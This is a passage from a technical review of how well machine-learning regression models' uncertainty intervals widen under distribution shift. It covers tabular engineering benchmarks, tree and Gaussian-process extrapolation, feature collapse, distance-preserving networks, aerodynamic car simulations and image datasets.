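The standard methods' intervals mostly widened too little, although MFVI's widened in line with its error on the power-plant data. The ensemble was at a disadvantage because Haq gave each of its ten members only a tenth of the training passes. Both versions of FDN produced intervals that widened far too much. On wing noise, the variance of the version that takes the previous layer's output as input rose by 28.5, equivalent to a standard deviation more than five times that of the training targets, while its squared error rose by only 0.3.

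The additional networks learn only from the training inputs. Outside the range of those inputs, the weight variances they produce are extrapolations, like the output of a variance head, and nothing in the training loss makes them match the error.

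## Sparse and empty regions of tabular data

Tabular data list the same measurements for every case. Gap splits withhold the middle of one measurement's range. In an October 2026 benchmark, Lawal and colleagues withheld one end instead, which forces the models to extrapolate. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets and repeated every run with five random seeds.

### Three levels of shift

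For each dataset, Lawal and colleagues chose a *shift variable* along which engineers might extrapolate in practice. One dataset covers 9,568 hours of power plant operation, and the models predict electrical output from ambient temperature and three other measurements. The shift variable is temperature, so the test simulates a heatwave hotter than anything in the plant's records.

The mildest level is a random split. It uses only the coolest 75% of hours and puts 70% of them in the training set and 30% in the test set. The second level is an overlapping shift, in which each hour enters the source data with a probability that falls with temperature. If $z$ is the temperature in standard deviations from its mean, that probability is

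$$P(\text{source}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}.$$

An hour one standard deviation cooler than average has an 82% chance of entering the source data, and an hour one standard deviation warmer has an 18% chance. The source and test sets both cover all temperatures, but the test set is mostly warm. In the third level, hard shift, models train on the coolest 75% of hours and are tested on the hottest 25%.

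| Dataset | Prediction | Source data under hard shift | Test data under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing area up to 25% | Glazing area of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Froude number above 0.35 |
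| Naval | Wear of a turbine compressor | Ship speeds up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Turbofan | Remaining life of an engine | Engines with compressor faults | Engines from a set that adds fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The first five hard shifts are extrapolations, and the last two are conditional shifts.

Four of the methods are a Gaussian process, a variational Bayesian network, MC dropout and a deep ensemble of five networks. All the networks had two hidden ReLU layers, and those in the last three methods also had a variance head. Four more methods predict the spread of the target without modelling uncertainty about the function. Three of these use decision trees and the fourth is a network that outputs quantiles. The remaining four are conformal methods, which adjust an interval using errors on held-out source data. One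 of them, weighted conformal prediction, may give no interval, so the averages across methods below cover the other 11.

Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on source data only, because an engineer has no outcomes from the new conditions when choosing a model. They set aside a fifth of the training rows and, for nearly every method, chose the settings with the lowest *Winkler score* on those rows. For a 95% interval, this score is the interval's width plus, if the true value falls outside, 40 times its distance from the nearest bound. It penalises both wide intervals and narrow intervals that miss.

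### Coverage from the random split to hard shift

The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Overlapping shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| MC dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
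| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Boosted trees with a variance output | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Conformal intervals of constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Testing only on a random split would not have revealed the drop in coverage shown in the last column. The three neural methods covered at least 92% of points on every dataset under the random split, but their coverage fell by 31 to 42 percentage points on average under hard shift.

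The reported errors and widths allow a rough estimate of how much the intervals widened. Under the random split, the deep ensemble's root-mean-square error was 5.1% of the target's range. If its predicted standard deviation matched this error, its 95% intervals were about 20% of the range wide. Under hard shift they were 41% wide, so they had roughly doubled, while the error had grown sevenfold to 36%. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

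| Method | Growth of error | Estimated growth of width | Estimated growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| MC dropout | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 7.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

These figures compare averages over all seven datasets, so the datasets with the largest errors dominate them. All four methods appear to have widened their intervals, but none widened them enough. The variational network widened its intervals the least.

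The Gaussian process appears best on average here, but its results varied widely between datasets. With conformal calibration, its intervals covered every point on the concrete data but only 32% on the yacht data. The other methods that always give an interval consistently lost coverage, and no method had the best Winkler score on more than two datasets. A statistical test found no systematic difference between the methods' ranks under hard shift, but such a test has little power with only seven datasets.

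*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) reports a smaller comparison on some of the same data, in which the rows farthest from the centre of the inputs were withheld. A heteroscedastic network's coverage fell from 1.00 on inner points to 0.50 on outer points for the naval data, and from 1.00 to 0.73 for the power plant data. A variational Bayesian network kept coverage of 1.00 on both datasets, which seems to contradict the 0.54 in the benchmark. But its intervals were already too wide on the inner points, since they covered every one. On the power plant data, its calibration error on inner points was 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the heteroscedastic network. Its high coverage on outer points may therefore come from this excess width rather than from widening.

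### Where the misses fall under overlapping shift

Suppose a test set has four equally large subgroups and the deep ensemble's coverage is 0.81 in the worst one. The other three must then average 0.94 to give its overall 0.91. Most users would get intervals with close to the nominal 0.95 coverage, while those in the worst subgroup would see almost four times the expected number of misses.

Lawal and colleagues defined the subgroups separately for each dataset. For concrete, yachts and ships, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, and the worst band is the one farthest from most of the training data. Users most need wider intervals in these sparse regions. For the power plant, the subgroups are bands of humidity, so coverage can also be uneven along a variable that nobody deliberately shifted.

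Coverage was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the worst subgroup than on average for most methods, but only 4 points lower for the conformal Gaussian process. This method multiplies the Gaussian process's standard deviation by a factor learned from held-out errors, so its intervals widen where training points are sparse and their overall scale is right for the source data. This works while some source data remain nearby, but it did not prevent the collapse on the yacht data, where the test region was empty.

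### Extrapolation, conditional shift and growing errors

Under hard shift, mean coverage was 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the two conditional ones. Every method's coverage was further from 95% under extrapolation. The errors also grew by very different amounts under the two kinds of shift, so the difference in coverage alone does not establish that conditional shift is less dangerous. The table gives the median error growth across methods. Its last column gives the coverage that 95% intervals would have if errors were normally distributed and interval widths did not change.

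| Dataset | Kind of hard shift | Growth of error | Coverage with unchanged widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Extrapolation | 1.4 | 84% |
| Concrete | Extrapolation | 3.6 | 41% |
| Energy | Extrapolation | 5.6 | 27% |
| Naval | Extrapolation | 14 | 11% |
| Yacht | Extrapolation | 70 | 2% |
| Turbofan | Conditional | 1.4 | 84% |
| Air quality | Conditional | 2 | 67% |

The calculated coverage in the last column averages 33% for extrapolation and 76% for conditional shift, so error growth alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The two conditional shifts were mild, and a stronger one could reduce coverage as much as extrapolation did. Actual coverage was higher than calculated by 13 points under extrapolation and 5 points under conditional shift. These gaps are a crude estimate of how much widening raised coverage, since real errors are not exactly normal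 and some methods did not start at 95%.

Across all 77 combinations of a method and a dataset, Lawal and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the growth in error and the loss of coverage. Some correlation is expected, because larger errors fall outside an interval of fixed width more often. But a method whose intervals always grew in step with its errors would not lose coverage as those errors grew. The strong correlation is therefore further evidence that the intervals did not widen enough.

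Methods with accurate predictions could also have poor intervals. The three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift were all tree-based, and their intervals covered only 40% to 55% of points because they barely widened. The deep ensemble's errors were twice as large, but its intervals covered 60%.

The air-quality data are a practical example of conditional shift. In one run, the deep ensemble and the Gaussian process both covered at least 93% of held-out hours from before December. In each month from December to March, the deep ensemble covered 77% to 84% of hours and the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74%. The Gaussian process methods had the highest average coverage under hard shift but the lowest on these data. Nearly all the winter readings were within the range of the training data, where these methods would not be expected to widen their intervals much.

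### Frozen trees

Three mechanisms explain most of the failures under extrapolation. The simplest occurs in decision trees, which split the inputs at thresholds and store one prediction for each region. Beyond the last threshold, the prediction stays constant, and so does the interval if it comes from the same tree.

Heating load rises with a building's glazing area. A quantile random forest's predictions at 40% glazing averaged 22.8 kWh per square metre over all buildings in the energy data, the same value it had learned at 25%. The observed average was 25.4. Intervals from the forest and the two boosted-tree methods covered 2% of the test buildings, and conformal calibration raised this only to 3% or 4%. Calibration adds a margin learned from errors inside the training range, where the intervals were already in the right place. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed,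 no tree-based method covered any points.

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) isolates the same effect with the function $y=2x_1+3x_2+x_3$ plus a little noise. In training, all inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the targets reach at most about 6. In the hardest test, all inputs lie between 1.3 and 2, so the targets lie between about 7.8 and 12. A tree whose predictions cannot exceed the largest training target must underestimate all of them. Placing a Gaussian process in each leaf reduced the error substantially, and predicted uncertainty then rose steadily with distance from the training range. Uncertainty should rise in this way, but that alone doesn't establish that the interval width matched the remaining error.

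### The kernel decides how wide

On the energy data, the Gaussian process's mean prediction at 40% glazing fell back towards the prior mean, to 21.9, while the ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. The Gaussian process's prediction was worse, but its interval widened, a sign that the prediction was unreliable.

How much it widens depends on the kernel. Lawal and colleagues compared the squared exponential kernel with Matérn kernels, which assume rougher functions. Take a single noise-free training point and a new input at 0.3 length scales from it. The predicted standard deviation is 29% of its prior value with the squared exponential and 43% with the Matérn-3/2 kernel. With the same length scale, the rougher kernel therefore widens sooner. But fitting also gives each kernel its own length scale and prior variance, so the final effect can go either way:

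| Dataset and method | Coverage, squared exponential | Coverage, kernel chosen on source data |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, Gaussian process | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Naval, conformal Gaussian process | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Energy, Gaussian process | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Energy, conformal Gaussian process | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The perfect coverage on the naval data came from intervals 1.99 times as wide as the target's range. An interval spanning only that range would also have covered every point, at about half the width. With the Matérn kernels, the intervals were 1.39 times as wide as the range, yet one point in five fell outside them.

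Other methods depend on their assumptions in the same way. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares a Gaussian process, a conformal network, a mean-field Bayesian network and an ensemble trained to keep its members apart in a one-dimensional example. All four gave similar intervals inside the training range and visibly different ones outside it. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) found that assumptions can also matter without any shift. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, they compared Gaussian processes with TabPFN, a network trained in advance on many artificial datasets. The Gaussian process had the better (lower) Winkler score on one test function with 100 training points, 0.11 against 2.46 for TabPFN, but the worse score on another function with 400 points, 1.59 against 0.50.

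### Ensembles that rank errors but underestimate them

Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median width-error correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods and about zero for constant-width conformal intervals.

Multiplying all the ensemble's widths by the right constant could restore its coverage without changing this ranking. Rescaling could also raise the tree methods' coverage, but it could not make their widths informative. Lawal and colleagues did not test rescaling the ensemble's widths. The growth in error ranged from 1.4-fold to 70-fold across their datasets, so a constant that suits one shift could be badly wrong for another.

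The ranking isn't guaranteed either. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) examined ensembles of networks that predict the energy of carbon structures, such as graphene and diamond, from atomic positions. As the structures moved beyond the training data, the ensembles' uncertainty sometimes levelled off or shrank, and the predictions were overconfident. These data are not tabular, but ensemble members can share a wrong extrapolation on tabular data too.

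### Why tuning on source data did not help

Tuning could have improved these methods under shift if settings that gave good intervals on source data also gave good intervals on shifted data. Lawal and colleagues tested this by comparing eight tuned methods with their default settings on seven datasets with five seeds, for a total of 280 comparisons at each level of shift.

| Level of shift | Correlation between gain on source validation and gain on test data | Share of cases in which tuning beat the defaults |
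|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.33 | 59% |
| Overlapping shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under overlapping shift, the validation set included some rows from the region that dominated the test set, so tuning could select settings that worked there, but under hard shift it included none. Two kernels can fit the source data almost equally well and still give very different intervals beyond it. Choosing between them by validation score then depends on differences that are irrelevant to extrapolation.

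Tuning had large effects on some datasets, but the gains and losses cancelled across datasets, which is consistent with the near-zero correlation. Choosing the kernel on source data made the conformal Gaussian process's Winkler score 419% worse on the naval data and 60% better on the energy data. The search covered only eight candidate settings for most methods, but trying more would not add information about the empty region.

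### Comparing estimates with the true uncertainty

The engineering data provide one true value for each input, so we can measure a network's error but not how uncertain a well-informed model should have been. A network can be right by luck in an empty region, even where a wide interval would still be reasonable. To distinguish luck from justified confidence, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built regression tasks whose true uncertainty they could calculate.

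They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and replaced the targets. For each task, they drew a function from a known prior, added noise with a known variance, and gave the resulting training data to the methods. They then applied Bayes' rule with the same prior, which produced 1,000 functions that remained plausible given those data. Let $m(x)$ be the mean of these functions at an input, $v(x)$ their variance and $\hat f(x)$ the tested method's prediction. The true epistemic uncertainty, which they call posterior excess risk, is

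$$v(x)+\bigl(\hat f(x)-m(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose the plausible functions for the rent data average €2,700 at 150 square metres, with a standard deviation of €150, and a network predicts €3,000. The true epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the plausible functions plus the square of the network's bias, $150^2+300^2$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of €335. An estimate that captured only the variance of the plausible functions would give €150.

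Wizgall and colleagues used three priors, based on Gaussian processes, sums of trees and small Bayesian networks, and four patterns of noise. They also varied where the training data lay. They sorted the rows of each dataset by distance from the centre, adjusting for the scales and correlations of the inputs, and divided them into five shells of equal size. In the balanced scenario, each shell supplied a fifth of the training data. In the other scenario, the outermost shell supplied none and the other four supplied a quarter each. Both scenarios used the same number of training points, so only their location differed. The study covered 312 conditions with ten seeds each.

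Seventeen methods were tested by ranking the evaluation points by estimated uncertainty and comparing that ranking with the one by true uncertainty. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise. Two methods did best on both. One uses a Gaussian process for the function and another for the noise. The other, SNGP, is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process and whose earlier layers are constrained to keep distant inputs apart. One of the worst methods trains a second network to predict the first one's squared errors on held-out data.

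Every method's epistemic estimate matched the variance of the plausible functions better than it matched the full risk. This is consistent with the bias problem that Jiménez and colleagues described for ensembles and extends the finding to many other methods. The estimates agreed only weakly with the squared distance between the prediction and the function that generated the data. Part of that weakness is unavoidable, because no method can identify which plausible function generated the data.

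Emptying the outer shell hardly changed which methods did best. The rankings in the two scenarios had a concordance of 0.98, where 1 means identical. But in both scenarios about four-fifths of the evaluation points lay in the inner shells, and the main results combine these with the outer points. A method could therefore rank highly because it works well near the data. The correlations also don't measure the scale of the estimates.

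A second experiment by Wizgall and colleagues tested gaps more directly. They trained methods on white wines and compared the methods' epistemic uncertainty for unseen white wines and for red wines. The score is the probability that a random red wine receives a higher value than a random white one. Most red wines lie far from the white ones, so distance alone scored 0.98. They then selected red and white wines at equal distances from the centre of the training data. The selected red wines had an unusual combination of features, with less sulphur dioxide but higher pH and acidity.

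| Source of uncertainty | Score, all wines | Score, equal distances | Red-to-white ratio of epistemic variance, equal distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance of plausible functions | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.27 |
| Gaussian processes for function and noise | 0.98 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| SNGP | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The first row and the last column come from tasks with Gaussian process functions, while the other scores average over all three priors. At equal distances, the true uncertainty was 36% higher for red wines. The deep ensemble's uncertainty was also higher for red wines, but the two methods that had led the main ranking showed hardly any increase, and SNGP's uncertainty was lower. MC dropout's score fell from 0.94 to 0.53, barely above chance.

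Among white wines the order was reversed. After allowing for distance, the pair of Gaussian processes had a correlation of 0.90 with the true variance, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble. A method can therefore be excellent near its training data and still fail to detect a gap in that data. This evidence comes from one pair of datasets with only 134 wines of each colour after matching, so it illustrates the problem but does not establish a general ranking.

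Wizgall and colleagues also examined why single networks fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network's hidden layers can map very different inputs to nearly the same features, and no output layer can then distinguish them. *Spectral normalisation* limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and in their networks it helped preserve the distances between inputs. For four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, it raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11. Strong weight decay, which also constrains the weights, achieved at most half of that gain. Deep ensembles and MC dropout did not improve, because their uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions. All these comparisons used the balanced scenario, so the gains may not carry over to an empty shell.

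## Unfamiliar images, spectra and shapes

An image or car body can be unfamiliar even when each pixel or surface point has an ordinary value, because the arrangement of those values can be new. Networks for such data first turn the input into learned features, so an interval can widen in response only if those features change with the new arrangement.

### New car bodies

Tangsali and colleagues (August 2026) tested this with whole shapes, using aerodynamic simulations of cars. They trained every model on 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. They then tested the models on 100 other fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estates. Estates differ more from fastbacks than notchbacks do because their rear is upright. The models predict air pressure and three components of friction at each point on the car's surface.

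The three methods share one network architecture. The Gaussian process model replaces the last layer with Gaussian processes on the learned features and adds a variance head. MC dropout (20 passes) and the five-member ensemble have no noise term, so the width of their intervals comes entirely from disagreement between passes or members. The table shows how pressure error and predicted standard deviation changed relative to fastbacks. The separation score is the probability that a random car of the new style has a higher average uncertainty than a random fastback.

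| Method | Body style | Growth of error | Growth of predicted standard deviation | Growth ratio | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Notchback | 1.045 | 1.001 | 0.957 | 0.51 |
| MC dropout | Notchback | 1.049 | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.45 |
| Deep ensemble | Notchback | 1.037 | 1.007 | 0.971 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process | Estate | 1.235 | 1.039 | 0.841 | 0.72 |
| MC dropout | Estate | 1.183 | 1.029 | 0.869 | 0.65 |
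| Deep ensemble | Estate | 1.346 | 1.108 | 0.823 | 0.88 |

No method's uncertainty reliably separated notchbacks from familiar shapes. The growth ratios look good only because the error hardly grew. Even a method whose intervals never changed would have scored about 0.96.

On estates, the ensemble's intervals widened most, but its error also grew most, so it had the lowest growth ratio. Its intervals widened by nearly a third of the amount needed to match the increase in its error, compared with about a sixth for the other two methods.

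Within each car, the intervals still tended to be wider where the errors were larger. On estates, the correlation between width and error across surface points was 0.71 for the Gaussian process and 0.56 for the other two methods, almost the same as on fastbacks. In an example estate, all three methods gave wide intervals near the rear edge of the roof, where the pressure errors were largest.

### Good coverage despite too little widening

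Before correction, the ensemble's nominal 95% intervals covered only 68% of values on familiar fastbacks. Tangsali and colleagues therefore multiplied each method's standard deviations by constants fitted to 100 separate fastbacks, with one constant for pressure and one for each friction component. They applied the same constants to all three body styles.

| Method | Fastback, before rescaling | Fastback, rescaled | Notchback, rescaled | Estate, rescaled |
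|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.900 | 0.949 | 0.927 | 0.911 |
| MC dropout | 0.511 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.681 | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.947 |

The ensemble's coverage of 0.947 on estates is compatible with its growth ratio of 0.823, because the growth ratio is for pressure alone and the coverage is averaged over pressure and the three friction components. The ensemble's relative friction errors rose by only 13%, 5% and 5%.

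A rough calculation shows that this averaging can hide a drop in pressure coverage. If pressure errors grow by a factor of 1.346 and interval widths by 1.108, the typical standardised residual grows by a factor of 1.21. With normal errors and 95% coverage to start, pressure coverage would fall to about 89%. If the friction intervals widened in proportion to their errors, average coverage over all four quantities would still be about 94%, and the average z-RMS would be 1.05, close to the reported 1.055.

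The remaining difference in coverage may arise because root-mean-square error gives large errors extra weight, whereas coverage counts every miss equally. If 98% of points keep their old errors and the other 2% have errors 6.4 times the old root mean square, the root-mean-square error rises by about 35%, but coverage falls by less than two percentage points. An engineer who needs the pressure at the rear of the car could therefore get poor intervals from a model with nearly perfect average coverage.

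The Gaussian process had a slightly better growth ratio than the ensemble on estates, but its coverage fell further, to 0.911, and its z-RMS reached 1.34. Growth in average error cannot explain that value, since it would give a z-RMS of only about 1.13 even if the friction intervals had not widened at all. Some large errors therefore probably occurred where the predicted width was small. Most of this model's width comes from its variance head, which was trained only on residuals from fastbacks.

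Tangsali and colleagues repeated the training three times for the Gaussian process and dropout, but not for the ensemble. On the new body styles, the rescaled z-RMS averaged 1.27 for the Gaussian process and 1.12 for dropout. It varied little between runs, so the difference between these two methods was not due to chance in a single run.

Designers often care most about total drag, which adds up forces over the whole surface. If errors at different points were independent, they would largely cancel in the sum. Calculating drag separately for each ensemble member keeps the errors that extend across the surface, and the resulting standard deviation of drag was 15 to 22 times larger than when errors were assumed independent. For dropout, the factor was only about 1.1. Neither method's drag uncertainty consistently identified the cars with the largest drag errors.

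### New wing angles and difficult crashes

In a second dataset, of simulated airflow around wing sections, the shift is in the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) rather than the shape. Tangsali and colleagues trained on 645 cases between −2.48° and 12.45° and tested on 196 cases up to about 2.5° beyond either end of that range. They compared only the Gaussian process and dropout.

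| Measure | Gaussian process | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error, familiar angles | 0.085 | 0.181 |
| Relative error, new angles | 0.150 | 0.191 |
| Growth ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| z-RMS after rescaling, new angles | 4.66 | 2.05 |
| Width-error correlation, new angles | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Separation score | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Both methods detected most of the new angles, and errors tended to be largest where the intervals were widest. But intervals rescaled on familiar angles were far too narrow for the new ones. Dropout's lower z-RMS is a doubtful advantage, because its predictions were already poor at familiar angles and had less room to get worse.

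The growth ratios understate the problem here. If every error and width had grown by the same factors as the averages, z-RMS would have risen to only about 1.4 for the Gaussian process and 1.3 for dropout. The observed z-RMS values are much larger, which means that some errors were many times the predicted standard deviation.

Simulated car crashes show that prediction can also be difficult when the input is familiar. The designs differ in the thickness of 33 parts, each within 20% of its normal value. In two of the seven held-out designs, rebound dominated the motion. The Gaussian process's error on those two was 3.54 times its error on the other five, while its predicted uncertainty was 0.99 times as large. For dropout, the error was 1.77 times as large and the predicted uncertainty 0.89 times. Both designs lay within the sampled range of thicknesses, so uncertainty based on distance from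 the training data would change little.

### When different inputs get the same features

A Gaussian process on learned features measures distance between features rather than between inputs. Suppose the rent network reduces each flat to a single feature, €20 per square metre minus €50 per kilometre from the centre. A 60-square-metre flat in the centre and a 150-square-metre flat 36 kilometres away both get the value €1,200. The Gaussian process therefore gives them the same interval, even if no training flat resembled the distant one.

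This failure is *feature collapse*, and training can encourage it, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explain. When the network and the Gaussian process train together, the objective contains the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\left|K+\sigma^2I\right|,$$

where $K$ now holds kernel values between the features of training inputs. Once the kernel's overall scale fits the targets, the term that measures fit settles near a constant, and training can improve the objective only by reducing this penalty. Take two training points with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.01 and kernel correlation $\rho$. The determinant is $1.01^2-\rho^2$, which falls from 1.02 when the features are unrelated to 0.02 when they coincide. Training therefore has an incentive to push features together.

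The penalty applies only to training points, but a network that maps them close together can map other inputs there too. In a two-dimensional example, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an unconstrained network on two clusters. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line, which put a point far from both clusters on top of the training data.

### Networks that preserve distance

Distance-preserving methods require the features $h(x)$ to satisfy

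$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for fixed positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing onto one feature, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from moving the features a long way.

A common way to obtain both bounds is a residual layer, $h(x)=x+g(x)$, which adds its input to the result of a calculation $g$. If spectral normalisation keeps $g$ from stretching distances by more than a factor $c<1$, the layer multiplies any distance by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. The guarantee weakens with depth, since twenty layers with $c=0.5$ could in the worst case shrink a distance a millionfold. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) also notes that most studies get better results with $c$ above 1, where this lower bound no longer holds.

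That paper proves a weaker property for convolutional networks. Under mild conditions, their residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of the images, so two images that differ only in fine texture may still get nearly the same features.

Preserving distances between inputs, even perfectly, helps only if those distances are meaningful. Spectral normalisation usually preserves the straight-line distance between pixel values. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) warns that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. D'Angelo and Henning's comparison of digits with clothing illustrates this problem.

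The constraint can still make a large difference. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two kinds of Gaussian process classifier on photographs of objects and measured how well their uncertainty separated these from pictures of house numbers. With the constraint, the separation score was 0.96 for both, up from 0.50 for one and 0.88 for the other. The constrained and unconstrained versions also had different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement, and the test did not involve regression intervals.

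The output layer also affects whether intervals widen. SNGP, the distance-preserving network that did well in the tests of Wizgall and colleagues, approximates its Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features. This makes its output layer a linear model, whose weights become nearly certain as data accumulate, like the slope of the Bayesian straight line. In a one-dimensional regression by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's interval outside the training range was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million points in the same range it was as narrow as at the data. Their method, DUE, instead summarises the training set with a few representative points, and its interval outside the range stayed wide.

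*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) suggests that feature collapse is one reason methods based on feature distance or density had lagged behind deep ensembles. Distance-preserving features are still used, for example in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

Feature collapse could explain the weak response to notchbacks, for which the epistemic part of the Gaussian process's pressure uncertainty was 2% lower than for fastbacks. This is a guess, because Tangsali and colleagues did not report how far apart the features were. They trained with a penalty on feature distances but warn that it does not rule out collapse. For the wings, where the angle of attack was itself an input, the epistemic part separated new cases better than the total did, with a score of 0.91 against 0.85. Its growth ratio was still only 0.71, so a method can separate unfamiliar inputs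 well and still produce intervals that widen too little.

### Eight image datasets from 2023

The broadest evidence here on images is older. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) assembled eight datasets in which a network predicts one number from a 64 by 64 pixel image. The training sets have 6,592 to 20,614 images each. They also made unshifted versions of the two synthetic datasets.

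All methods used the same type of network. Before testing, Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted each method's intervals to reach the target coverage of exactly 90% on validation images from the same source as the training images. The table shows coverage on the test images for intervals of constant width, a network with a variance head, and an ensemble of five such networks.

| Prediction | Shift | Constant width | Variance head | Ensemble |
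|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | None | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Number of cells | Training images have 51–150 cells, test images 1–200 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Angle of a chair | None | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Angle of a chair | 30–60° missing from training | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Wealth of an area | Other African countries | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted in training, filled in test | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
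| Size of a brain tumour | Other scans, split at random | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austria to Australia | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Area of cell nuclei | Different hospitals | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Area of buildings | Two US cities to rural Austria | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Every method worked without a shift, but none reached 90% coverage on any of the eight shifted datasets. In another version of the cell data, training lacked the middle half of the counts, and the ensemble's coverage was 71%, compared with 59% when training lacked the two ends. Assuming that test counts are evenly spread and familiar ones keep 90% coverage, the ensemble covered about 51% of unfamiliar counts in the gap and 27% beyond the ends. This fits the expectation that data on both sides of a gap limit the error.

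Gustafsson and colleagues measured interval length only on validation images, so their results do not show directly how much the intervals widened on test images. For heart volume, however, the ensemble's intervals were narrower than the constant-width ones on validation images (40 against 47 units) but covered far more test images. The ensemble must have widened its intervals for the filled hearts, predicted their volumes more accurately, or both.

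The pattern reversed for cell nuclei. The ensemble's intervals were 12% wider on average than the constant ones on validation images, but they covered only 55% of test images, while the constant ones covered 84%. The ensemble's widths may have shrunk on images from the new hospital, which used different staining procedures. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the result, but it shows that input-dependent widths can do worse than constant ones.

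They also tried withholding predictions for images whose features lay in regions with little training data, with the threshold set to reject 5% of validation images. On the cell images with unfamiliar counts, this rejected 46% of the test set and raised the variance head's coverage from 0.54 to 0.89. On the heart images, it raised coverage only from 0.73 to 0.75. Complete feature collapse can't explain the small gain, because 29% of the heart images were rejected for unusual features, well above the 5% rejected in validation. Adding spectral normalisation brought no significant improvement.

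### Wealth from satellite images

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras or countries. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare Bayesian methods, mostly on classification. The paper's one large regression task was wealth prediction, which is also among the eight image datasets. The paper measured calibration error, the average gap between nominal and actual coverage across several confidence levels.

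| Method | Countries in the training data | New countries |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| SNGP | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| MC dropout | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Rank-1 variational inference | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The intervals were too narrow in every case. Rank-1 variational inference did best. It uses a simplified distribution over the weights with five components, so it can represent several distinct solutions, as an ensemble does. SNGP did worse than the ensemble both before and after the shift. Seligmann and colleagues had set its spectral normalisation limit to 6 for image tasks, but a residual layer is guaranteed to preserve distances only when the limit is below 1.

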